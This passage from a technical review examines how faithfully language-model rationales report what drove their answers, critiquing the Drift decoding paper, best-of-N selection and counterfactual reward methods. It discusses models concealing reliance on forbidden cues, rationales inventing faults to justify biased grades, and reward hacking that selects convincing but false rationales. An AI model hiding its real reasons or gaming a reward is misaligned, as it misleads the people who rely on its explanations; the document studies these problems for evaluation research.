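| Parcalabescu and Frank | Several consistency tests, in 11 models | No relationship found or ruled out |
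| Wang and colleagues | Effect of shared internal features, within model families | More faithful |

The first two results are compatible because a more capable model may depend less on its written reasoning and still be better at reporting which part of the input mattered. A claim that a method "improves faithfulness" therefore means little unless we know which test was used.

Siegel and colleagues (2025) also offer a version of their correlation that needs only the model's answers, so it works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. It gives most of the same information as the original.

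### Whether silence about a hint is unfaithful

The planted-cue test has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* offers evidence that a rationale omitting the cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

The researchers first took rationales that had failed the cue test and replaced them with dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 72% for one combination of model and hint. The answers that changed had depended on the rationale, even though it never mentioned the hint.

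They then sampled many rationales for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance for Gemma-3-4B was close to 90% with 16 samples. The other small models stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

The 90% figure could hold even if most rationales omit the hint. If each had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 independent samples would include at least one mention 89% of the time. The result is still encouraging for a decoder, because a reward could pick out a rationale that mentions the hint.

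The strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let *x* be the original input, $x_h$ the input with the hint, *r* and $r_h$ the rationales written for each, and *p* the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, r) - p(x, r), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, r_h) - p(x, r)$$

Suppose the grader gives 0 points with probability 0.10 on the original script. Adding the professor's opinion but keeping the old rationale raises this to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Removing the opinion but using the rationale written when it was present gives 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. In the three smaller models, the indirect effect of a professor's opinion was reliably different from zero on every task, even when the rationales never mentioned the professor.

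This shows that silent rationales often affect the answer, but not that they explain why it changed. A grader swayed by the professor's opinion might invent a fault in the account of exocytosis and then lower the grade because of it. The indirect effect would be large, but the student would still not know that the professor's opinion had led to the lower grade.

The language model that judged whether rationales mentioned the hint was also unreliable. It had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so it missed most real mentions. The researchers repeated the two dependence tests using only rationales that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

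The criticism is a valid objection to using the acknowledgement rate as a general measure of faithfulness. Readers still need the rate because it measures how often the model disclosed an influence that changed its answer. It is best to report it as an acknowledgement rate, alongside a test of whether the answer depends on the rationale.

### When the test resembles the reward

A reward-guided decoder that picks the highest-scoring of many rationales will do well on any test that resembles its reward, even if the rationales are no more faithful. This problem did not arise when these tests were applied to ordinary models.

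Suppose an inserted word appears in 30% of the base model's rationales, regardless of its effect on the grade. Best-of-8 sampling with a reward for repeating words from the input would then return a rationale containing the word 94% of the time, cutting failures on the insertion test from 70% to 6%. But the rationales would still mention influential and irrelevant words equally often, so the correlation between mention and effect would stay at zero.

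Designers are unlikely to choose such a crude reward, but an expert model trained on detailed comments may have a similar effect, because it favours rationales that include details from the student's answer. This is a reason to be cautious about Drift's two scores, which also come from edited inputs.

The same shortcut also works on a planted-cue test. If the reward favors mentioning a professor's opinion, the model will mention it even when it didn't affect the answer. The test should count these false acknowledgements as errors, as Hase and Potts do.

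If the same language model scores candidates during decoding and evaluates the results, decoding will tend to select rationales that the model mistakenly scores highly, and the evaluation will repeat those mistakes.

At least one test should therefore be one that is not used in the reward. For example, if the reward is computed by rerunning the grader with a professor's opinion removed, the independent test might rerun it with misspellings corrected or long answers shortened, and use a different model as judge. The designer should also not use these edits to tune β, the number of particles or the prompt, because repeated tuning on a test gradually makes it part of the reward. Results on a related test cannot replace results on this one, since Hase and Potts found that training on cues in favour of an option did not help with cues against one.

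A reward derived from a test may even fail to improve results on that test. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on an objective designed to lower their unfaithfulness score. On one set of mathematics problems, the score was 19.7% after this training and 19.8% after ordinary training, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. It was 17.3% before any training.

### Running the comparison

The whole program has to run on the edited inputs with the same rewards, number of samples and selection rule as on the originals. If a school used best-of-16 for the original scripts and a single sample for the edited ones, it could not tell the effect of the edit from that of the sampler. In a system like Drift, the classifier chooses the grade, so it must also be given the edited script.

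Random sampling can change a grade even when an edit has no effect. A grader that gives 1 point with probability 0.8 and 2 points with probability 0.2 will give different grades in 32% of pairs of runs on the same script. An insertion test with one run per version would count many of these differences as effects of the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues avoided the problem by always taking the most probable token. A sampler cannot do that, but a tester can run it perhaps 20 times on each version and compare how often each grade appears. Comparing two batches of runs on the unedited script then shows how large a difference arises by chance.

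To find out whether steering helped, the school should test the steered and unsteered programs on the same scripts with the same edits. Suppose 200 edits change the grade under both programs. The unsteered rationales reflect the edit in 80 cases and the steered ones in 100:

| | Steered rationale reflects the edit | Steered rationale does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsteered rationale reflects the edit** | 70 | 10 |
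| **Unsteered rationale does not** | 30 | 90 |

Steering gained 30 cases and lost 10, an improvement of 10 percentage points. The usual approximation for paired data gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would widen the interval to 0.3 to 20 points, because it ignores that some edits are easy or hard for both programs.

Steering may also change which edits affect the grade. If the planted opinion changes the unsteered grader's grade on 60 scripts and the steered grader's on 30, the two acknowledgement rates are calculated from different sets of scripts. The school should then report how often each grader's grade changed, and each grader's acknowledgement rate on the scripts where both grades changed.

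When several edits come from one script, their results are related, and the simple formula makes the interval too narrow. A bootstrap handles this by drawing whole scripts at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and recalculating the improvement. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated improvements gives the interval.

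## What Drift's experiments show

Li and colleagues tested Drift on seven datasets: four exam questions from the ASAP collection of student answers, the natural language inference (NLI) datasets SNLI and MNLI, and TruthfulQA. They randomly sampled 100 items from each and used two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. With Llama, they also tested the expert model and the classifier on their own to show what combining the three models adds.

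### What the accuracy figures count

A text pattern extracts the label from each output, and any output that doesn't match counts as wrong. A model that grades an answer correctly but writes "I would award two points" may therefore be marked wrong. The paper does not report how many outputs failed to match. If 40 of the base model's 100 outputs had failed, an accuracy of 28% would mean it graded 28 of the other 60 correctly, or 47%. Some of Drift's gain over the base model may therefore come from better formatting.

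*RubricWorld* (2026) reports that in the test split of the first ASAP question, 57 answers earned 0 points, 64 earned 1, 79 earned 2 and 51 earned 3. Always guessing "2" would be right 31% of the time. If this is Drift's first question, as seems very likely, the Llama base model's 28% is no better than that constant guess. A constant guess can do better on other ASAP questions. *Short Answer Grading Using One-shot Prompting and Text Similarity Scoring Model* (2023) used a subset in which more than half of the answers scored 0.

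An earlier paper from the same group handled this problem better. In *Distilling ChatGPT for Explainable Automated Student Answer Assessment*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2023) reported quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large errors more than small ones, while the Drift paper reports only accuracy. Li and colleagues also concluded that some of the human grades may be wrong, so even a perfect grader might not reach 100%.

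### The two faithfulness scores

For student answers, the experimenters remove one clause *w* and generate a new rationale. With $R_o$ for the original rationale and $R_n$ for the new one, the score is the drop in similarity:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Sim}(w, R_o) - \mathrm{Sim}(w, R_n)$$

Suppose removing the student's account of exocytosis lowers the answer's similarity to the rationale from 0.70 to 0.55. The score is the difference, 0.15. A rationale that never reflected the clause would score about zero. The paper does not name the similarity measure.

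The paper also gives two different rules for choosing which clause to remove. In the main text, this is the clause most similar to the original rationale, but in the appendix's pseudocode it is the sentence most similar to the key elements in the marking scheme. The pseudocode's rule gives a fairer comparison because every method loses the same sentence. The main text's rule picks the clause for its high similarity to the original rationale, so the similarity will tend to fall when the program writes a new rationale, even if that rationale has nothing to do with the edit.

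For NLI and TruthfulQA, the score is the share of new rationales that contain an inserted word. The NLI pseudocode inserts an irrelevant adjective at a randomly chosen position. For TruthfulQA, GPT-4 modifies the sentence and returns the word it changed.

Unlike the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues, Drift's version also counts cases where the answer stays the same, and a higher share of rationales mentioning the inserted word is always scored as better. A rationale therefore gets credit for mentioning the word even if the word had no effect on the answer.

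### Results with Llama

Each cell gives accuracy followed by the faithfulness score. The classifier writes no rationales, so it has only an accuracy.

| Dataset | Base model | Expert alone | Drift | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP question 1 | 28%, 0.034 | 76%, 0.094 | 57%, 0.052 | 85% |
| ASAP question 2 | 28%, 0.051 | 48%, 0.114 | 68%, 0.050 | 72% |
| ASAP question 3 | 45%, 0.042 | 71%, 0.061 | 90%, 0.058 | 91% |
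| ASAP question 4 | 38%, 0.001 | 67%, 0.053 | 84%, 0.102 | 88% |
| SNLI | 49%, 0.110 | 76%, 0.130 | 69%, 0.150 | 86% |
| MNLI | 57%, 0.090 | 76%, 0.090 | 77%, 0.190 | 88% |
| TruthfulQA | 47%, 0.020 | 70%, 0.240 | 73%, 0.180 | 100% |
| **Average** | **42%, 0.050** | **69%, 0.112** | **74%, 0.112** | **87%** |

Drift's accuracy is on average 32 percentage points higher than the base model's, far more than chance could explain with 700 items. Its faithfulness score is also higher on six of the seven datasets.

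The comparison with the expert is much less favourable to Drift. Drift's labels are 5 points more accurate, but the average faithfulness scores are identical to three decimal places. That average combines drops in similarity with shares of rationales, which are different quantities. On student answers alone, the expert averages 0.081 and Drift 0.066. Drift's better NLI results offset this gap, and Li and colleagues suggest they may reflect the larger base model's better use of context.

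Anyone who can run Drift already has the expert, so they could use a simpler system in which the classifier chooses the label and the expert writes a rationale for it. This system's labels would be the classifier's, so its accuracy would be 87%. Its rationales might score about as well as the expert's do now, although they could change when the expert has to justify a label it didn't choose. The group's 2023 paper used a similar prompt, which gave ChatGPT the score and asked for a rationale, but the Drift paper doesn't compare Drift with this simpler system.

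### Labels lost on the way

According to the abstract, Drift improves reliability "without sacrificing performance". That is true compared with the base model, but Drift is 13 points less accurate than the classifier, even though its first step is supposed to impose the classifier's label.

If all methods ran on the same items, these figures give a minimum number of correct classifier labels that Drift lost. On question 1, the classifier was right 85 times and Drift 57 times, so Drift lost at least 28 correct grades. Across the seven datasets, it lost at least 92 out of 700. Some of these outputs may have begun with a non-label token, which Drift's rule allows. Labels of several tokens could explain losses on NLI and TruthfulQA, but not on question 1, where every valid grade is a single digit. With Mistral as the base model, Drift reached 80% on that question, which suggests that the problem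 was Llama's formatting.

Li and colleagues also tested each reward on its own. The classifier's restriction alone improved accuracy on student answers but lowered it below the base model's on NLI and TruthfulQA. The expert's reward alone improved accuracy on most tasks or left it about the same. Using both gave the highest accuracy and faithfulness score on all three tasks.

Surprisingly, the restriction does harm alone but helps when combined with the expert. A plausible explanation is that the restriction leaves some badly formed candidates, and the expert, which learned the format from its training data, gives them low scores. If so, the expert contributes to Drift's accuracy partly by filtering out bad outputs.

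### How much could be chance

With 100 items per dataset, small differences could easily be due to chance. On SNLI, 15 of Drift's rationales contained the inserted word, compared with 11 of the base model's. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 13 percentage points.

Comparing the methods item by item could narrow the interval, but the paper does not give results for individual items. The SNLI gain would be unconvincing even in the most favourable case, where Drift mentioned the word in all 11 cases where the base model did and in 4 others, because a difference this large would arise by chance one time in eight.

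The MNLI gain, from 9 to 19, is borderline significant. The ordinary approximation gives a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the methods were equally good. Correcting for small counts raises the p-value to 0.07. An item-by-item test could give anything from 0.002 to 0.09, depending on how much the two sets of mentions overlap. The rise on TruthfulQA, from 2 to 18, is too large to explain by chance.

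The margins of error for student answers are unknown because the paper doesn't report how much the similarity drops varied. Liu and colleagues do report a margin of error for each of their unfaithfulness scores. If the drops for individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 100 answers each would be about 0.03. Drift's gain of 0.018 on question 1 would then be well within the range expected from chance, while its gain of 0.101 on question 4 would be outside it.

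The Mistral results provide a partial check:

| Task | Base model | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers, average of four | 37%, 0.015 | 78%, 0.041 |
| SNLI | 47%, 0.140 | 79%, 0.150 |
| MNLI | 41%, 0.070 | 78%, 0.160 |
| TruthfulQA | 43%, 0.170 | 72%, 0.200 |

The gains in accuracy are again large. The faithfulness score rises on every dataset, but often only slightly. The difference amounts to one rationale on SNLI and three on TruthfulQA. On question 4, Drift raised Llama's score by 0.101 but Mistral's by only 0.003.

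The three datasets with inserted words give larger samples when combined. With Llama, mentions rise from 22 to 52 out of 300, a gain of 10 percentage points with an interval of about 5 to 15. With Mistral, they rise from 38 to 51, a gain of 4 points with an interval of about −1 to 10. The best evidence for a real effect is that Drift scores higher than the base model in 13 of the 14 comparisons. But these comparisons are not independent, because the experiments used the same tasks and similar reward models for both base models.

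### A combined score that magnifies small differences

Li and colleagues also rank the methods by an overall score, which adds accuracy to a rescaled faithfulness score:

$$\mathrm{Overall} = \mathrm{Accuracy} + \frac{F - F_{\min}}{F_{\max} - F_{\min}}$$

*F* is the faithfulness score, and $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values for that dataset. The paper's faithfulness columns contain the original values, although they are labelled as normalised in the captions.

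On MNLI the range is 0.07 to 0.19, a width of 0.12. The ten additional rationales that mention the inserted word therefore add 0.10/0.12, or 0.83, to Drift's overall score. Its 20 additional correct labels add 0.20, so each mention counts as much as about eight correct labels.

The result also depends on which experiments set the range. The maximum for SNLI is 0.220, which appears in none of the results tables. Using the highest value in those tables, 0.150, would raise Drift's overall score on SNLI from 1.05 to 1.69.

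Averaged over the seven datasets, Drift scores 1.356 overall and the expert scores 1.290. The expert would lead by 1.351 to 1.287 without MNLI, and would also lead without question 4, so the data do not support a general ranking of the two.

*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for large reasoning models, gives another reason to keep the two measures apart. It found no significant association between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for the model and task, and it recommends reporting faithfulness alongside accuracy. A sum of the two can rise because labels improved, because rationales mentioned more words, or both, and a teacher choosing a grader would want to know which.

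### Attention to detail or copying

To find out where the faithfulness gain comes from, Li and colleagues examined the vocabulary of the rationales. They picked out subject words from the student answers using TF-IDF, which gives high weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare across the collection. Words such as "experiment", "replicate" and "nuclear" mostly had higher weights in Drift's rationales than in the base model's.

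They then measured overlap between the rationales and the prompt with BLEU, which counts matching words and matching runs of words:

| Length of match | Base model | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.106 | 0.452 |
| Two words | 0.090 | 0.333 |
| Three words | 0.058 | 0.167 |
| Four words | 0.025 | 0.058 |

The paper treats higher overlap with the prompt as a sign of greater faithfulness. The higher overlap does show that Drift's rationales are less generic, and the low figure for four-word runs suggests that they seldom copy long passages. But the prompt contains the question and instructions as well as the student's answer, so repeating the question can also raise overlap.

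Copying would also raise both faithfulness scores. A rationale that repeated the student's answer would omit any clause removed from the answer and include any word inserted into it, regardless of what had determined the grade.

A comparison of two experts makes this concern more serious. For student answers, Li and colleagues replaced the grading expert with the science model, Einstein-v2-7B. These are the averages over the four questions:

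| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | 35% | 0.032 |
| Drift with the science expert | 59% | 0.096 |
| Drift with the grading expert | 75% | 0.066 |

Li and colleagues call the science model the weak expert and emphasise that it still improves on the base model, which is useful for anyone without a specialised expert. But the weak expert scores higher on faithfulness than the strong one on all four questions and its average accuracy is 16 points lower, so a designer choosing between them has to give up some accuracy or some faithfulness.

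If expertise in grading made rationales faithful, the grading expert should have scored higher. Perhaps the science model steers decoding towards text that restates the science in the student's answer, while the grading expert steers it towards examiners' phrases such as "two key elements". Restating the answer would raise the similarity score whether or not it explained the grade. Overlap figures for each expert could test this, but the paper gives them only for Drift as a whole. It also doesn't test the science model alone, so we cannot tell what Drift adds to it.

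The classifier's predictions should be the same with either expert, so the difference in accuracy must arise later. On question 3, the classifier was right 91 times, but Drift with the science expert was right only 67 times. A model that has never seen grading reports may be poor at rejecting candidates that lack a proper grade. This fits the idea that the grading expert filters out bad outputs.

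### The comparison with logit fusion

Li and colleagues compare their rationale reward with logit fusion, which mixes the expert's and base model's probabilities at every token. On student answers, fusion averaged 31% accuracy and a faithfulness score of 0.026, both less than half of Drift's. They attribute the difference to lookahead, but in the algorithm they print, the expert scores only text already generated.

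The comparison is undermined by a footnote reporting that fusion produced no response for more than half of the samples, because the mixed probabilities did not suit the base model. The paper does not specify how it scored these failures. If they counted as wrong grades, fusion was right in over 62% of the cases where it responded. If they also counted as zero for faithfulness, the remaining rationales averaged more than 0.052, not far below Drift's 0.066.

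The experiment therefore shows mainly that this version of fusion failed. Rationale-Enhanced Decoding also uses fusion and gives usable answers, although it combines two distributions from the same model. A fair test of the rationale reward would need a fusion weight that lets the base model finish its answers.

### Running time

For question 4, Li and colleagues report the following times on one graphics card, with a limit of 100 tokens:

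| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Base model with beam search | 88 minutes |
| With the classifier's restriction | 100 minutes |
| With the expert's reward | 103 minutes |
| Drift | 116 minutes |

Drift took 32% longer than beam search. Separately, the two rewards added 12 and 15 minutes, which together make up almost all of the 28-minute increase. If the run covered the 100 sampled answers, the base model took about 53 seconds per answer and Drift about 70, which would be slow for texts this short.

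These runs used a beam size of 3, whereas the main experiments allowed up to 10 particles, so the full configuration could take longer than the table suggests. Beam search is also a slow baseline because it extends several texts at once. Drift would be slower still relative to writing a single rationale. The paper gives no running time for the expert alone, which would be the most useful comparison because the expert and Drift have the same average faithfulness score.

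### The perfect score on TruthfulQA

The classifier answered all 100 TruthfulQA questions correctly. Li and colleagues write that it learned from the dataset's "train set" and that their reward models did not train on the evaluation test sets. But TruthfulQA has no official training set. Its 817 questions are test questions, intended for models that have not trained on any of them (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021).

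The classifier is AllenAI's *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*. AllenAI built it to replace the original benchmark's judge model, which had been trained to label answers to the same questions as true or false. The original judge's training data included 6,900 reference answers written by Lin and colleagues, and the benchmark's multiple-choice options come from those answers. If AllenAI trained the replacement on the same data, that training included the options in Drift's test, each with the correct label.

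The overlap is very likely, although confirming it would require the exact training data. A judge for this benchmark is meant to be trained on its questions, since it is used to evaluate new models' answers to them. According to the model's documentation, it "may fail to generalize to new prompts". The perfect score should therefore not be read as evidence that a classifier could guide Drift this well on unfamiliar questions.

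There is a similar concern about the TruthfulQA expert, which was also trained on part of the benchmark. Researchers who train on TruthfulQA have to make their own split. For example, *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) uses two-fold cross-validation, training on half of the questions and testing on the other half. The Drift paper refers readers to the expert's original publication for the split and does not say whether any of Drift's 100 test questions were in the expert's training data.

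Leaving out TruthfulQA hardly changes the accuracy averages with Llama, which become 41% for the base model, 69% for the expert, 74% for Drift and 85% for the classifier. The faithfulness averages become 0.055 for the base model, 0.090 for the expert and 0.100 for Drift. This puts Drift slightly ahead of the expert, but the clearest faithfulness gain over the base model disappears. On the two remaining NLI datasets, mentions of the inserted word rise from 20 to 34 out of 200, a gain of 7 percentage points with an interval of about 0 to 14.

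### Limitations and later work

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the label rule is strict and that they have no results for open-ended answers. They also note that they tried only a few of the many available expert models, so it remains unclear how an expert's knowledge should match the task.

The Drift paper does not discuss its small samples or the possibility that its scores reward copying. The researchers also did not ask people to assess Drift's rationales, although the same group had people assess rationales in 2023. Such ratings could at least show whether the added details were accurate and relevant to the grade.

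As of December 2026, no later study appears to have independently replicated Drift's experiments or compared Drift directly with another decoding method. Tapwal and colleagues cite Drift in one sentence of their review of earlier work but do not test it. A replication would need much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11% to 15%, it would need about 1,100 items per method if the results are unpaired, and fewer if the two methods tend to mention the inserted word on the same items.

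## How searching harder affects accuracy and faithfulness

Generating more candidates usually produces one with a higher reward. At first this may improve both the answers and the rationales. But a larger search is also more likely to find text that scores well for the wrong reason, so the results depend on the number of candidates, *N*, as well as on the reward.

### How far best-of-N moves the output

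For any text, let *u* be the share of the base model's texts that score no higher. If no texts tie and each is individually unlikely, an ordinary sample is equally likely to have any *u* between 0 and 1. The best of *N* samples has the largest *u*, which has density $N u^{N-1}$ and makes log *u* equal −1/*N* on average. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)\right] = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

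With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Several earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In one of their examples, the base model writes one of two texts with equal probability. Best-of-N can at most return the better text every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the earlier example of the grader with two openings, best-of-16 moves the output by 1.29 nats, compared with a bound of 1.84.

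Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-N beats an ordinary sample at most *N*/(*N* + 1) of the time.

| *N* | Upper bound on divergence | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 nats | 99.9% |

Going from 16 to 64 candidates quadruples the computation and raises the highest possible win rate by only 4 points, but it lets the output move another 1.3 nats away from the base model.

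A small divergence from the base model suggests that the output keeps most of the model's abilities, but statements that the model rarely makes can still disappear. If a share *q* of the model's rationales say that it relied on a cue, removing all of these statements requires a divergence of only −log(1 − *q*), which is about 0.03 nats for *q* = 2.7%.

The divergence in the other direction averages over the texts the base model writes, so it increases much more when selection makes some of them rare. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of *N* − 1 − log *N* for it, or about 12.2 nats at *N* = 16.

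### Why faithfulness can rise and then fall

Suppose 70% of the biology grader's rationales are vague, 25% are faithful and 5% are convincing but false, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Best-of-N returns a false rationale if any of the N samples is false, and a faithful one if the samples include at least one faithful rationale and no false ones.

| *N* | Average reward | Vague | Faithful | Convincing but false |
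|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 24% | 57% | 19% |
| 6 | 1.15 | 12% | 62% | 26% |
| 16 | 1.56 | Under 1% | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 1.96 | Near 0% | 4% | 96% |

The average reward keeps rising as the search grows, but the share of faithful rationales peaks at six candidates. Up to that point, a larger search mainly replaces vague rationales with faithful ones, but beyond it, the search mostly replaces faithful rationales with false ones.

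Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises without a matching improvement in what it is supposed to measure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in experiments with standard best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, for best-of-N and two related methods, that the expected true reward has at most one peak as selection becomes stronger. The peak may come at *N* = 1, in which case any selection does harm.

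### Selecting text without knowing what caused the answer

Most reward models take only the prompt and the response as input, so they give a rationale the same score whether or not it reports the real cause of the answer. They may also give honest rationales lower scores. For example, if the biology grader deducts a point for "disolves" despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore spelling, an honest rationale reveals that the grader broke the instruction. A reward model may well give a higher score to a rationale that cites an invented fault in the account of exocytosis.

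Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, first checked whether a reward model had this preference. For each of 200 algebra problems, a large language model wrote one wrong response and two correct ones, only one of which admitted using a supplied solution. Both correct responses scored highly when the prompt did not forbid using the solution, but when it did, the response that admitted using it scored lower and the other correct response still scored highly.

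They then built two tests in which a model has access to a cue that it should not use:

- **Math Book** contains 254 multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt includes a "math book" with the solution to the problem, and an instruction not to use the book's solutions.
- **BiasQA** contains 315 sentences in which the model fills a gap with a male or female pronoun. Each sentence names an occupation, such as toolmaker, and the prompt tells the model not to rely on stereotypes about occupations.

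To measure how much the model relied on the cue, the researchers also ran both tests without it. In Math Book, they replaced the solution with one from an unrelated problem, and in BiasQA, they replaced the occupation with a neutral word such as "person".

In one Math Book problem, a patient takes five tablets, one every 15 minutes. Without the solution in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75 minutes. With the solution, it counted the first tablet at 0 minutes, as the solution did, and correctly answered 60. Its rationale correctly explains why the answer is 60 but never mentions the solution.

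The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B, with a 27-billion-parameter reward model choosing the best of 16 responses. Acknowledgement here is the share of all responses that mention using the cue, including those the cue did not affect.

| Selection | Cue present | Math Book: correct | Math Book: acknowledged | BiasQA: stereotyped | BiasQA: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | No | 56.4% | 0.1% | 49.1% | 9.8% |
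| One sample | Yes | 75.2% | 2.7% | 56.7% | 23.3% |
| Best-of-16 | No | 78.6% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 8.1% |
| Best-of-16 | Yes | 93.6% | 1.7% | 72.4% | 30.3% |

With the solution provided as a cue, best-of-16 raised Math Book accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgement fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Ferreira and colleagues see this as a greater potential for deceptive responses, but the evidence is mixed. Accuracy rose more without the solution, by 22.2 points compared with 18.4, so much of the gain probably came from selecting better reasoning. But access to the solution reduced errors by 43% with one sample and by 70% with best-of-16. The fall in acknowledgement is only two or three responses out of 254, which is within the variation between runs. The safest conclusion is that selection made the answers much more accurate without making the model acknowledge the solution more often.

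BiasQA gives clearer evidence that selection can increase reliance on a cue. Best-of-16 hardly changed the answers when the sentence said "person", but it raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4% when the sentence named an occupation. The effect of the occupation therefore grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points. Acknowledgement of the cue also rose, from 23.3% to 30.3%, so selection did not simply favour responses that failed to acknowledge it. Acknowledgement grew more slowly than reliance, but the language model that judged it agreed with human labels on only 79% of BiasQA responses and tended to find acknowledgements that were not there. Agreement on Math Book was 95%.

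The researchers also counted unfaithful responses question by question. A response counted as unfaithful if it gave the correct or stereotyped answer without acknowledging the cue and the model answered differently without the cue. This count rose steadily with *N* in both tests. However, the researchers compared the best of *N* responses with the cue to one random response without it. In Math Book, even with no solution in either prompt, best-of-16 was right 78.6% of the time and a random response 56.4%, so the difference in selection alone would have led the same comparison to flag at least 22% of the problems.

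### Giving the reward model counterfactual evidence

Ferreira and colleagues propose telling the reward model when the cue seems to have influenced an answer. For best-of-16, the procedure is:

1. Generate 16 responses to the original prompt.
2. Remove or replace the cue, and generate 16 responses to the changed prompt.
3. Pair each original response with a random response to the changed prompt, and compare their answers.
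4. If the comparison suggests that the cue mattered, append a sentence to the original response admitting its use.
5. Score all the original responses, including any added sentences, and return the one with the highest score.

The two versions of the method differ in step 4. The simpler one adds the disclosure whenever the two answers differ. The stricter one adds it only if the original answer matches the cue and the other answer does not. An answer matches the cue if it is correct in Math Book or stereotyped in BiasQA.

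| Version of best-of-16 | Math Book: correct | Gap closed | BiasQA: stereotyped | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present, ordinary reward | 93.6% | – | 72.4% | – |
| Cue present, disclosure if answers differ | 92.3% | 9% | 65.7% | 32% |
| Cue present, disclosure if only the original answer matches the cue | 87.5% | 41% | 57.5% | 71% |
| No cue, ordinary reward | 78.6% | 100% | 51.5% | 100% |

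The stricter version closed 41% of the gap in Math Book and 71% in BiasQA. The paper's main text mistakenly gives both versions' percentages under one label, but the detailed results show which version each pair belongs to. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the stricter version closed 65% and 75% of the gaps, and the simpler one only 15% and 4%. Adding the disclosure to every response had little effect, so the improvement depended on which responses received it.

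The simpler version needs no information about which answer the cue favours, but it handles random variation badly. If the model picks "his" or "her" at random when the sentence says "person", the program would add the disclosure to about half of the stereotyped answers and half of the others, which gives the reward model no useful information. The stricter version would never add the disclosure to an answer that went against the stereotype.

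But the stricter version can penalise answers that did not depend on the cue. If the model solves a problem half the time without the supplied solution, about half of its correct answers will receive the disclosure even if the solution had no effect on them. Giving the disclosure only to correct answers lowers accuracy by itself, so closing the gap does not prove that the program identified the responses that depended on the cue.

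Both versions rely on one random pair of answers, but the program already has 16 answers to the changed prompt. It could use this evidence better by comparing how often each answer appears in the two sets.

The method also does little for readers of the rationale. The added sentence goes only to the reward model, and the model's own acknowledgements remained almost as rare as before. In Math Book, the stricter version raised them from 1.7% to 1.8%. The method mainly selects answers that depend less on the forbidden cue. It also seems to need a prompt that forbids the cue, since without one the reward model in the first experiment did not penalise admissions. A school that wants students to know about an influence could show them the disclosure if the underlying test is reliable.

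This method depends on having a good counterfactual input. Correcting "disolves" is easy and doesn't change the biology, but deleting the whole clause would also remove the student's account of exocytosis, and the grade might then fall for a legitimate reason. Ferreira and colleagues knew which part of each prompt contained the cue. For other tasks, they suggest using one language model to find protected information in the input and another to rewrite it, but subtle cues would remain hard to find.

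### What voting can change

A program can also use more samples to take a majority vote. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested this with four models from late 2025 on 100 school mathematics problems. Each model generated 1, 5 or 20 chains of thought per problem, and the program returned the most common answer. Each model also answered every problem without reasoning. The faithfulness score is the share of individual chains whose answer differs from the one given without reasoning.

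| Model | Accuracy at *N* = 1, 5, 20 | Faithfulness score at *N* = 1, 5, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |

The program generates each chain independently, so the number of chains can't affect the content of any one of them. This contradicts Mehta's explanation of the results for Claude, which is that generating several chains causes "overthinking" and leads the model to reconsider answers that were right at first. Averaging over more chains should make the score more precise without changing its expected value. If 27% of chains differ from the short answer when the program generates one per problem, about 27% should also differ when it generates five.

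The figures for Claude also conflict with each other. At *N* = 1, 78 reasoned answers were correct and only 27 differed from the short answers, so at least 51 of the 100 short answers were correct. At *N* = 5, only about 11% of the reasoned answers matched the short ones. If the individual chains were still 78% accurate, at most 33% of the short answers could have been correct (the 11% that matched, plus the 22% where the reasoned answer was wrong). Yet both runs used the same problems, and the program generated the short answers at temperature zero to keep them stable.

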